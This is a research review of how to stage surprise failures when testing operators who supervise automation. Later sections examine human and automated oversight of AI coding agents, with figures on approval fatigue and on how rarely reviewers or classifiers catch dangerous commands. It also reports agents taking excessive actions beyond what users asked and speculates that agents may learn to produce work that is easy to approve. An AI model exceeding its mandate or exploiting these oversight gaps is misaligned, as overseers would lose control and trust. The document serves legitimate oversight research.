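Testers can stage one failure for each operator, late in the test and without warning, and make their estimates more precise by testing more operators. Dangerous failures are so rare that testers have to stage some, but operators who encounter one every few hours will learn to look for the next.

The formula for the best interval between checks gives a rough size for this effect. With the values used earlier, a sensible operator would check a system that fails once in 1,000 hours about every 4.5 hours. If testers add a staged failure every four hours and the operator treats it as real, the best interval falls to 17 minutes. The test would then measure a far more watchful operator than the system will have in service.

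### The first failure an operator meets

Merlo, Wickens and Yeh (2000) and Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) reported evidence for the first-failure effect. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) provides some particularly useful figures for testers, from an experiment with the simulated life-support system that Manzey's group also used in its later work.

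The aid raised an alarm when it detected a fault, and it also diagnosed faults. The experimenters warned all 23 engineering students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also failed to detect two of the ten faults in training. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly but gave no alarm for the tenth or the 13th.

Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80 per cent missed the first silent fault and 22 per cent missed the second. Among students who had met silent faults in training, the share was 18 per cent both times, so the second fault was probably not much easier to see. Experiencing a single failure had apparently helped the warned students almost as much as training had helped the others.

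These percentages imply that eight of ten warned students missed the first silent fault and two of nine missed the second. With so few people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44 to 97 per cent, so the data are convincing evidence that the miss rate fell but give only a rough estimate of how much.

A flight-simulator study gives some reason to doubt that the effect is universal. In *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*, Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) gave pilots a display that predicted the paths of their own aircraft and another they had to avoid. Occasional wrong predictions hurt performance somewhat, but the pilots knew how unreliable the predictions were and divided their attention fairly well between them and the aircraft's actual positions.

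The two results may be compatible. The students knew only that the aid could fail. The pilots knew roughly how often to expect an error, so they had less to learn from the first one.

Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 radar experiment is weaker evidence for the effect than it looks. Students with the aid were only about two seconds faster at the aid's last failure than at its first. The gap between the groups closed mainly because students without the aid became slower. Practice may have offset tiredness in the group with the aid, but the experiment can't confirm that.

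Testers can't know in advance whether a system will produce a first-failure effect, so it is safer to assume that it will and to analyse each operator's first failure separately.

### Training that includes failures

If experiencing a failure makes operators check more, instructors could include failures in training. In the 2008 experiment, students who had experienced silent faults in training looked up 19 readings a minute while the aid reported no problem, compared with 14 for the others. The experimenter also gave students feedback on their fault detection after each 20-minute training unit, which may account for part of the benefit.

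The benefit did not extend to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings they needed to verify them. At the 14th fault, 74 per cent of all the students followed a wrong diagnosis, even though the aid had already failed to raise two alarms.

Bahner and colleagues describe the opposite result from a 2006 study in which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper included wrong diagnoses in the training. The students then verified diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more while the aid reported nothing. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found in 2008 that failures in training made operators less complacent. Instructors should therefore probably include failures of every function they want operators to check in training.

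None of this shows how long the benefit lasts. The students in the alarm experiment trained and were tested on the same day, whereas soldiers may finish a course months before their system fails. Testers could stage a failure after the burn-in to see whether the training still has any effect.

The test crew should take the same training course as later crews. If only the test crew encounters failures in training, its detection rate will probably be too high to represent later crews.

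### Why rare targets are easy to miss

Frequent staged failures could make operators seem better at catching failures than they are, even if the operators checked the system no more often than usual. People who search images for weapons or tumours miss a larger share of them when they are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment with simulated baggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, and the share of targets missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the effect with letters, driving hazards, moving displays, baggage X-rays and medical images.

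The effect also appears in professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found that breast-screening readers missed 30 per cent of cancers in the clinic but only 12 per cent of the same cancers when cancers were common, as reported in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Because the cancers were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap. The readers may also have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. Testers who stage many failures would have both problems, because operators would see failures often and could tell they were being tested.

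People seem to adjust to the frequency of each kind of target separately. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.

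Part of the effect may be sensible. Suppose each image gives the searcher an impression of how suspicious it looks, measured as a score. Scores for harmless images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for images with a target follow the same curve with a mean of 3. The searcher reports a target whenever the score exceeds a threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold at prevalence p is:

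x = 3/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3

At 50 per cent prevalence the threshold is 1.5, and the searcher misses about 7 per cent of targets, as Wolfe's participants did. At 1 per cent prevalence the threshold rises to 3.03, and the searcher misses 51 per cent of targets but makes far fewer errors in total, because false alarms fall from 7 per cent of harmless images to 0.1 per cent. Judged by total errors, people who missed 30 per cent of rare targets were rather cautious. But total errors are a bad standard for an airport, where missing a bomb is much worse than opening a harmless bag.

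A higher threshold probably explains only some of the misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage X-rays, confirms that hits and false alarms both fall when targets are rare, and that searchers also look at fewer objects in each image. Some misses may come from hasty key presses, which people can correct if they get the chance.

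These percentages don't transfer directly to a supervising operator. A baggage screener must judge every bag, and the image stays on the screen until they do. An operator watching a drone can go an hour without having to respond to anything, and the evidence of a failure may disappear. The bias is probably in the same direction, though, so operators are likely to detect a larger share of failures in a test full of them than in service.

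### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports stage a kind of failure every day with threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know the threat is artificial and has to respond as usual. If the screener flags the bag, they see a message that the software added the threat, and the system records a hit. If they clear it, they see a message that they missed the threat. If they flag a bag whose image the software hasn't altered, staff search it as usual.

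The method gives supervisors a detection rate for each screener and each type of threat. Suppose a screener sees 1,000 bags a day and the software adds a threat to one in 100. After 20 working days the screener has been shown 200 artificial threats, so a detection rate of 80 per cent would have a standard error of only about 2.8 percentage points.

But this is the detection rate when one bag in 100 contains a threat, and real threats are much rarer. The rate also applies only to the kinds of threat in the software's library. The results from the game suggest that a screener who often sees artificial guns may still miss an unfamiliar bomb.

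It is less clear whether artificial threats also make screeners better at finding real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises later experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Adding common targets to help people find rare ones did not work, and neither did making people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the effect, and they also increased false alarms. Threat image projection provides feedback, but it usually spreads the threats thinly through the day.

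Breast-screening research is not very encouraging either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials (extra images with known targets) did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. That is a demanding comparison, so catch trials might still help someone who screens alone. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a 2026 paper on a similar idea, describes the effect as "particularly stubborn" in earlier research.

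Unlike an operational test, threat image projection never stops, so if it makes screeners more alert, they are more alert at work as well as in the measurements. A military programme could also stage failures throughout a system's service life, which would make frequent failures in the operational test realistic. Failures staged only during the test will probably make operators look better than they are.

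If staging is permanent and nearly every failure is artificial, operators may hesitate over a real one because they assume it is another exercise. Airports reduce this risk by waiting until the screener has responded to reveal that a threat was artificial.

### How many operators does one surprise failure need?

Molloy and Parasuraman's method of one failure per session avoids teaching operators to expect failures, but each operator then provides only a single yes or no. Comparing two groups therefore takes a lot of people. If the true detection rates are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, the number of operators needed in each group is approximately:

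n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For detection rates of 80 and 50 per cent, n is 38.5, so each group needs 39 operators. An exact test, which is safer with small groups, needs about 45 per group.

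| Detection rates to tell apart | Operators per group |
|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 20 |
| 80% and 50% | 39 |
| 80% and 65% | 138 |
| 80% and 70% | 294 |

With only 12 operators per group, testers would detect a difference between 80 and 50 per cent about a third of the time at best. A non-significant result would therefore not show that experience had done no harm.

Small groups can also make a perfect result look better than it is. Suppose all 12 of 12 experienced operators notice the failure. If the true detection rate is p, the chance of this result is p¹². The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5 per cent:

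p¹² = 0.05, which gives p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

The result is therefore compatible with operators missing up to 22 per cent of failures. To show that they detect at least 90 per cent, testers would need 29 operators with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Even operators with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would pass the 29-operator test only 23 per cent of the time.

Testing operators who work as a crew requires even more people. If three people share a console and any of them can raise the alarm, a staged failure produces one result for all three. Comparing 39 crews with another 39 would therefore take 234 people. Few programmes have that many during an operational test, but they could stage one failure in each unit that receives the system and combine the results over several years. They would have to keep the type of failure and the time limit the same, and record any software changes.

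Testers with few operators can treat the rate of checking as the main result, since they can measure it hundreds of times per person without staging any failures. They can then stage a failure to test whether operators who check less also miss more.

### What repeated failures gain and what they spoil

Staging several failures per operator looks like an inexpensive way to get more data. But failures that the same person meets are not independent, because some operators are simply more attentive than others. If each of k operators meets m failures, and the correlation between two results from the same operator is ρ, the data are worth about as much as this number of independent results:

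km ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The table shows the result for 12 operators and an assumed correlation of 0.3.

| Failures per operator | Total failures | Equivalent independent results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 60 | 27 |
| 10 | 120 | 32 |

The equivalent number can never exceed 12 ÷ 0.3, or 40, however many failures the testers stage. Most of the gain comes from the first few failures.

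Those extra failures may also distort the measured miss rate. If testers staged ten failures per operator and, as in the alarm experiment, the miss rate fell from 80 per cent on the first to 22 per cent on later ones, they would record an average of 28 per cent. The large sample would make that figure look precise, but it would be far too low for operators who have worked for months without seeing a failure.

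Driving researchers face the same trade-off. According to *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, repeating the same conditions gives a more reliable estimate of how drivers respond, but drivers may become practised at handling a few specific failures. Varying the failures reduces this practice, though drivers still learn that the automation can't be relied on.

Testers could wait between failures for operators to relax again, but nobody seems to know how long this takes at a real console. *How Can I Trust You?* hypothesizes that drivers monitor the automation more right after a failure, then gradually less as it works again. In the life-support experiment with wrong diagnoses, one early failure still affected checking about two hours later. Testers who log checks can wait until an operator's checking rate returns to its earlier plateau before staging another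 failure. Even then, the operator may remember what the last failure looked like.

A second failure may be more useful if it affects a different function, since missed alarms did not make most students suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. But Bahner and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread between functions. Testers should therefore start with the failure they care about most, and use later ones mainly to learn how well operators respond once they are on alert.

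### A design that testers could use

Testers need three groups of operators to separate the effects of automation from those of experience. One has completed the burn-in, another has just finished training, and the third does the same job without automation. Testers can test the first two groups at the same time by staggering the start dates of the burn-in.

Each operator meets one unannounced failure, and every group has the same time limit. The manual group is the baseline. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of the failures, while operators new to the automation catch 80 per cent and those experienced with it catch 50 per cent. Using the automation would then lower the detection rate by 10 percentage points at first, and experience with it would lower the rate by another 30. If the manual group caught only 55 per cent, the display would be the more obvious problem.

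Testers can also compare the manual group with operators who have noticed the fault and taken over. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* notes that people can be slower or less accurate when they take over from failed automation than when they work without automation.

Operators must also be able to recognise the fault. Reichenbach and colleagues trained students to find faults manually on the first day, tested them on the second, and admitted only those who passed. Without a similar check, testers could mistake poor training for complacency. They should run the check well before the staged failure, since a fault-finding test on the same morning would remind operators to look for faults.

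The staged failure should come late in the burn-in or the formal test, at an unpredictable time. Reichenbach and colleagues told every student to expect five half-hour blocks, then ended the experiment after one or four, so nobody could prepare for a failure at the end. Field testers can keep the timing unpredictable without misleading anyone if they say that the test may last up to two weeks and stage the failures on various days. Staging them during routine work would be even better, because operators become more careful once visiting evaluators arrive.

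As soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what information the student had looked at and what it had shown. The answers distinguished students who hadn't checked the evidence from those who had looked at it without taking it in. If a unit can't stop mid-mission, a tester can ask the same questions when the watch ends, before the operator discusses the event with colleagues.

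### Keeping a staged failure safe

Testers can stage a failure by making the machine misbehave or by falsifying only its display. If a drone really leaves its route and the operator doesn't notice, it may hit something. If the display falsely shows that the drone has strayed, ignoring it does no harm, but an attentive operator may "correct" the course and send the drone the wrong way. The safety backup has to cover both the failure and the operator's response to it.

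For a drone, the backup could be a second pilot at another site with independent position data and the ability to take control. Testers should work out the last moment at which the operator could still intervene successfully, and have the backup take over just after it. If the backup acts earlier, the test will count some operators as having missed a failure they would have noticed in time. Testers should use a simulator for failures involving live weapons, and for any other failure that leaves no safe margin between the operator's last chance to intervene and an accident.

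The operator should not see the backup or know when it is active. An operator who can see a safety pilot may leave some of the checking to them, much as Waymo's test drivers relied on a colleague in the car. Testers also need a code word that always means a real emergency, so that nobody mistakes an accident for part of the test.

### Consent and debriefing

Operators can consent to a staged failure without knowing when it will come. Before the burn-in, testers can explain that they may stage failures over the next few months, that a hidden backup will limit the danger, and that they will record how operators respond. They should also explain who will see the results. Soldiers may find it hard to refuse a request from their commander, so someone outside the chain of command should ask for their consent.

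This warning may make operators a little more careful, but the evidence suggests its effect would be small. The students in the alarm experiment were explicitly warned on the day of the test, and most of those who had not experienced a failure in training still missed the first one. A general warning weeks earlier would probably have less effect. Testers can therefore tell operators that failures may be staged without losing much of the surprise.

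The tester should debrief each operator privately soon after the failure. Operators who missed it may believe they nearly caused an accident, and those who caught it may have lost confidence in a sound system. The tester should explain that the failure was staged, show what evidence was available and answer questions. Commanders should receive results for the group rather than for individuals, because operators who fear punishment have a reason to warn their friends about the test.

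### Stopping word from spreading

Even a vague rumour of a failure could ruin the test. Operators who hear that the system failed on Tuesday will probably watch it more closely on Wednesday, whether or not they know that testers staged the failure. Asking people to keep quiet until the test ends is worthwhile, but it is unlikely to be enough in a unit that eats and sleeps together.

The best way to stop operators from warning each other about a staged failure is to finish the tests quickly. Testing 39 operators at one a day would take almost eight working weeks, but testing ten a day on separate consoles would take four days. Testers can run as many sessions as possible on the same shift, keep operators who have finished away from those who have not, and hold the group debriefing after the last session. If the schedule has to be longer, they can use several equally visible faults in random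 order, so that a rumour about one doesn't help operators detect another.

Testers should also check the data for signs that word of the staged failures has spread. If operators who haven't yet met a failure begin checking more often after the first session, they have probably heard about it. A detection rate that rises from the first operators tested to the last is another sign, provided the testers assigned the order at random. At the debriefing, testers can ask each operator what they had heard beforehand, then later report the results with and without those who knew. Alternating new and experienced operators prevents a rumour from helping one group more than the other, though the rumour can still make both look more attentive than they are.

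## Does the same decline appear when people supervise AI agents?

People who review the work of AI agents approve more of it and comment on it less as they gain experience. This looks like the decline seen in some drivers and console operators, but it doesn't prove that experienced reviewers miss more errors. Nobody seems to have measured the same reviewers' detection rate over weeks or months.

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. So far, people have used agents mostly for programming. In one common arrangement, the agent asks permission before each action that could do harm, and a programmer may answer dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. Most requested actions are in fact harmless, so approving one without reading it rarely has a bad result. In another arrangement, the agent submits finished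 code, and a person reviews it before it becomes part of the project.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, uses the term "approval fatigue" in its engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* to describe people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, which makes a competing tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

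That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because if three requests in 100 are bad, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 per cent. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, but a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach.

The same announcement describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17 per cent when it appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

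This test staged one surprise failure per person, and the large sample makes the overall rate fairly precise. The decline is harder to interpret, because it could be approval fatigue or an ordinary vigilance decrement. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 requests by then may have been the fastest clickers.

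Most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many would have recognised the danger if asked to study the command. It also used the results to justify replacing manual approval with "auto mode", in which another model checks each action.

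If fatigue were the main problem, fewer approval requests should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared several ways of giving permission among 113 people without software backgrounds. Each person supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, such as spending money.

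People who set rules received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and a person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. These counts imply that they blocked about 40 per cent of excessive actions, compared with about 60 per cent for people who decided on each action individually. The two designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer requests make people careless. But the group that blocked more still let through about four in ten excessive actions in a single short session, before weeks of use could have formed a habit.

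Some users stop reviewing requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. The paper covers only reported cases, so it can't show how often approval prevents damage.

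### Missing errors that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people review an agent's finished work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. In a billing task, for example, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

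Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. When they failed to fix one, they still usually rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others, although the longer time presumably includes making the repair.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, so a tester who only counted checks would have rated almost everyone as attentive. But in 23 tasks they did only something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example. In 35 they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

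Participants also improved with experience, fixing 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. If they had grown complacent, the rate should have fallen. However, between the rounds they had seen the results of their first three solutions, so many had just learned that they had missed something. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant to the task. In ordinary work, a missed defect may not come to light for months, so reviewers may not get this feedback.

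The effect of a visible failure may be brief, although an early failure had a longer-lasting effect in the life-support experiment. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 results come from only six people, and the study's overall totals imply one more success than these two groups contain. If it belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18 per cent. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive and recommend longer studies. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), which observed programmers supervising agents for 40 minutes, also recommends longer studies.

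### Code reviewers followed over months

The closest evidence on longer experience comes from public software projects. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. The data covered about seven months of 2025, and individual reviewers' records ran for up to 178 days.

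The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their records to 36.8 per cent in the second. The change was larger between the first and last tenths of their experience.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

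The approval rate rose only for agents' code, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code. In January, they approved 30.7 per cent of agents' pull requests and 37.8 per cent of those written by people in the same projects. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1 per cent, while the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. That argument is rather weak, because reviewers often comment to point out problems, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Developers updated all four main agents during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

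They also tried to separate experience from calendar time, and found that experience was more closely related to approval. But they fitted a separate model to each reviewer, which is less convincing than comparing reviewers with different amounts of experience in the same week. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time the code spent waiting for someone to open it, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading the code.

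One survey gives some evidence against a general loss of interest in checking. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, questioned the same 95 engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. Over those six months, the engineers reported a modest shift from creating code towards verifying it. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and coding tools have become much more autonomous since then.

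Programmers also vary their scrutiny deliberately. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and found that scrutiny depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of an action. They advise developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue.

### Approving less and interrupting more

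Experienced users may also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

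Anthropic regards this as a change in how users supervise. Users who approve every action in advance have little reason to interrupt, but once they let the agent run, they have to step in when it goes wrong. In the IDA paper's terms, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop. A tester who looked only at approvals would conclude that supervision was declining and miss the increase in interruptions.

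Interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision, though. Of 500,000 sampled interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came when the user had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic doesn't report how often users failed to interrupt when they needed to, so an interruption rate of 9 per cent could mean they caught most of the agent's serious mistakes or only a few.

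Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. People who gave up on the tool early contribute only to the figures for new users. Following a fixed group from its first session to its 750th would remove this last problem.

### Does supervising agents erode the skills it requires?

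In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, people get less practice at it, become less able to judge the result, and then approve it more readily. If developers train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which give reviewers even less reason to think critically.

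The evidence supports some of these steps much better than others. The article is a position paper and contains no new data. For the loss of skill, it cites research on automation and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It also cites experienced developers who assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. But writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and developers who rely on tests may still be able to check code properly. The last step, in which training on careless approvals makes later oversight worse, is the researchers' inference, and they call the loop "potential".

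*Looks Fine to Me* gives the argument some indirect support. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57 per cent of silent defects, compared with 17 per cent for beginners, so a reviewer who lost programming skill would probably miss more defects. However, Dissanayake and colleagues found no relationship between experience with agents and success, though with only 36 participants they could easily have missed one.

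Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. These are good reasons to doubt that adaptation will be easy, but they don't show that reviewers' abilities are falling.

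Researchers could test the claim by giving the same reviewers code with known errors every few months for a year, warning them on only some occasions that the code contained an error. Reviewers who found errors only after a warning would have become complacent. Those who gradually stopped finding comparable errors even with a warning would have lost skill. Rotating reviewers, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might help with complacency, while reviewers who had lost skill would need regular practice without AI.

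### How far does the comparison with cockpits and cars hold?

Reviewing an AI agent's work is much like watching an autopilot. Most of what the system does is fine, the reviewer usually has other work to do, and skipping a check rarely has immediate consequences.

However, an agent that asks permission waits for an answer. A reviewer can spend an hour on one command or ask a colleague, while a driver may have only a few seconds. Slow responses in agent studies are therefore often a good sign. Users lose this extra time once they let the agent run without asking, but they can still undo many mistakes if they notice them. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible.

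A reviewer can also read faulty code carefully and still miss the error, whereas anyone who looks properly at a gauge can tell that the pointer is out of range. A low detection rate is therefore much weaker evidence of complacency than it was in the flight simulation. Testers need a baseline detection rate from reviewers who have plenty of time and know that an error may be present.

Reviewing an agent's actions leaves better records than watching the road in an automated car, so testers could follow reviewers' habits for months without eye trackers. However, a quick approval may only mean that the reviewer has seen the same harmless command many times.

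### What if the model changes before the burn-in ends?

Coding agents often change before testers can finish a burn-in period, which relies on the system staying roughly the same. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it began making auto mode the default on several plans. The models changed too, from the Claude 4.6 generation mentioned in the original engineering post to Claude Opus 5 in the August announcement.

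A 12-week burn-in that began on the day of the preview would have ended on 16 June, leaving about eight weeks before the default way of supervising the agent changed. A 90-day time constant would require a 30-week burn-in, which would have lasted until 20 October.

A burn-in for a coding agent could be fairly short if users' habits depend on hours of use rather than weeks elapsed. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, or 80 hours in four weeks.

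Users' habits may also persist when the model changes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that the increase was smooth across model releases, so users apparently didn't reset their habits with each new version. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns only one turn in 1,000 and turn length doesn't measure how closely anyone was watching.

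If habits do carry over, evaluators could keep a standing group of experienced reviewers and test them on each new version instead of starting a new burn-in. But a new model may make different mistakes while these reviewers still trust it because the old one worked well.

### When should an evaluation count human review as a safeguard?

Developers often list human approval among the protections that make an agent safe to use. If they measure its value only with fresh reviewers, they may overestimate it. Suppose fresh reviewers stop 60 per cent of dangerous actions, but the same people stop only 20 per cent after three months. Then 80 of every 100 dangerous actions will get through, twice as many as the evaluation predicted. A test with 18 actions per person, like Yan's, could not detect even a decline that appears after 50 requests.

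New reviewers can also do worse than experienced ones because they don't yet know the agent's typical mistakes. Testing experienced reviewers could therefore raise or lower the estimate.

Human review may add less when it overlaps with other safeguards. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of all the dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 that auto mode missed, or about 5 per cent. Combining the two safeguards would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If they had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

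The testers were not working alongside auto mode, however. People who see only the few requests an automated check can't settle might read them more carefully, or they might assume the check has already caught anything dangerous. An evaluation would have to test people and auto mode together to find out.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the low detection rate in its own experiment partly supports it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Evaluators who want to count that review as a safeguard should test whether people who have used the agent for months can catch the current version's errors that automated checks miss. If they can test only newcomers, they should count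 human review as a safeguard only for the early period of use they tested.
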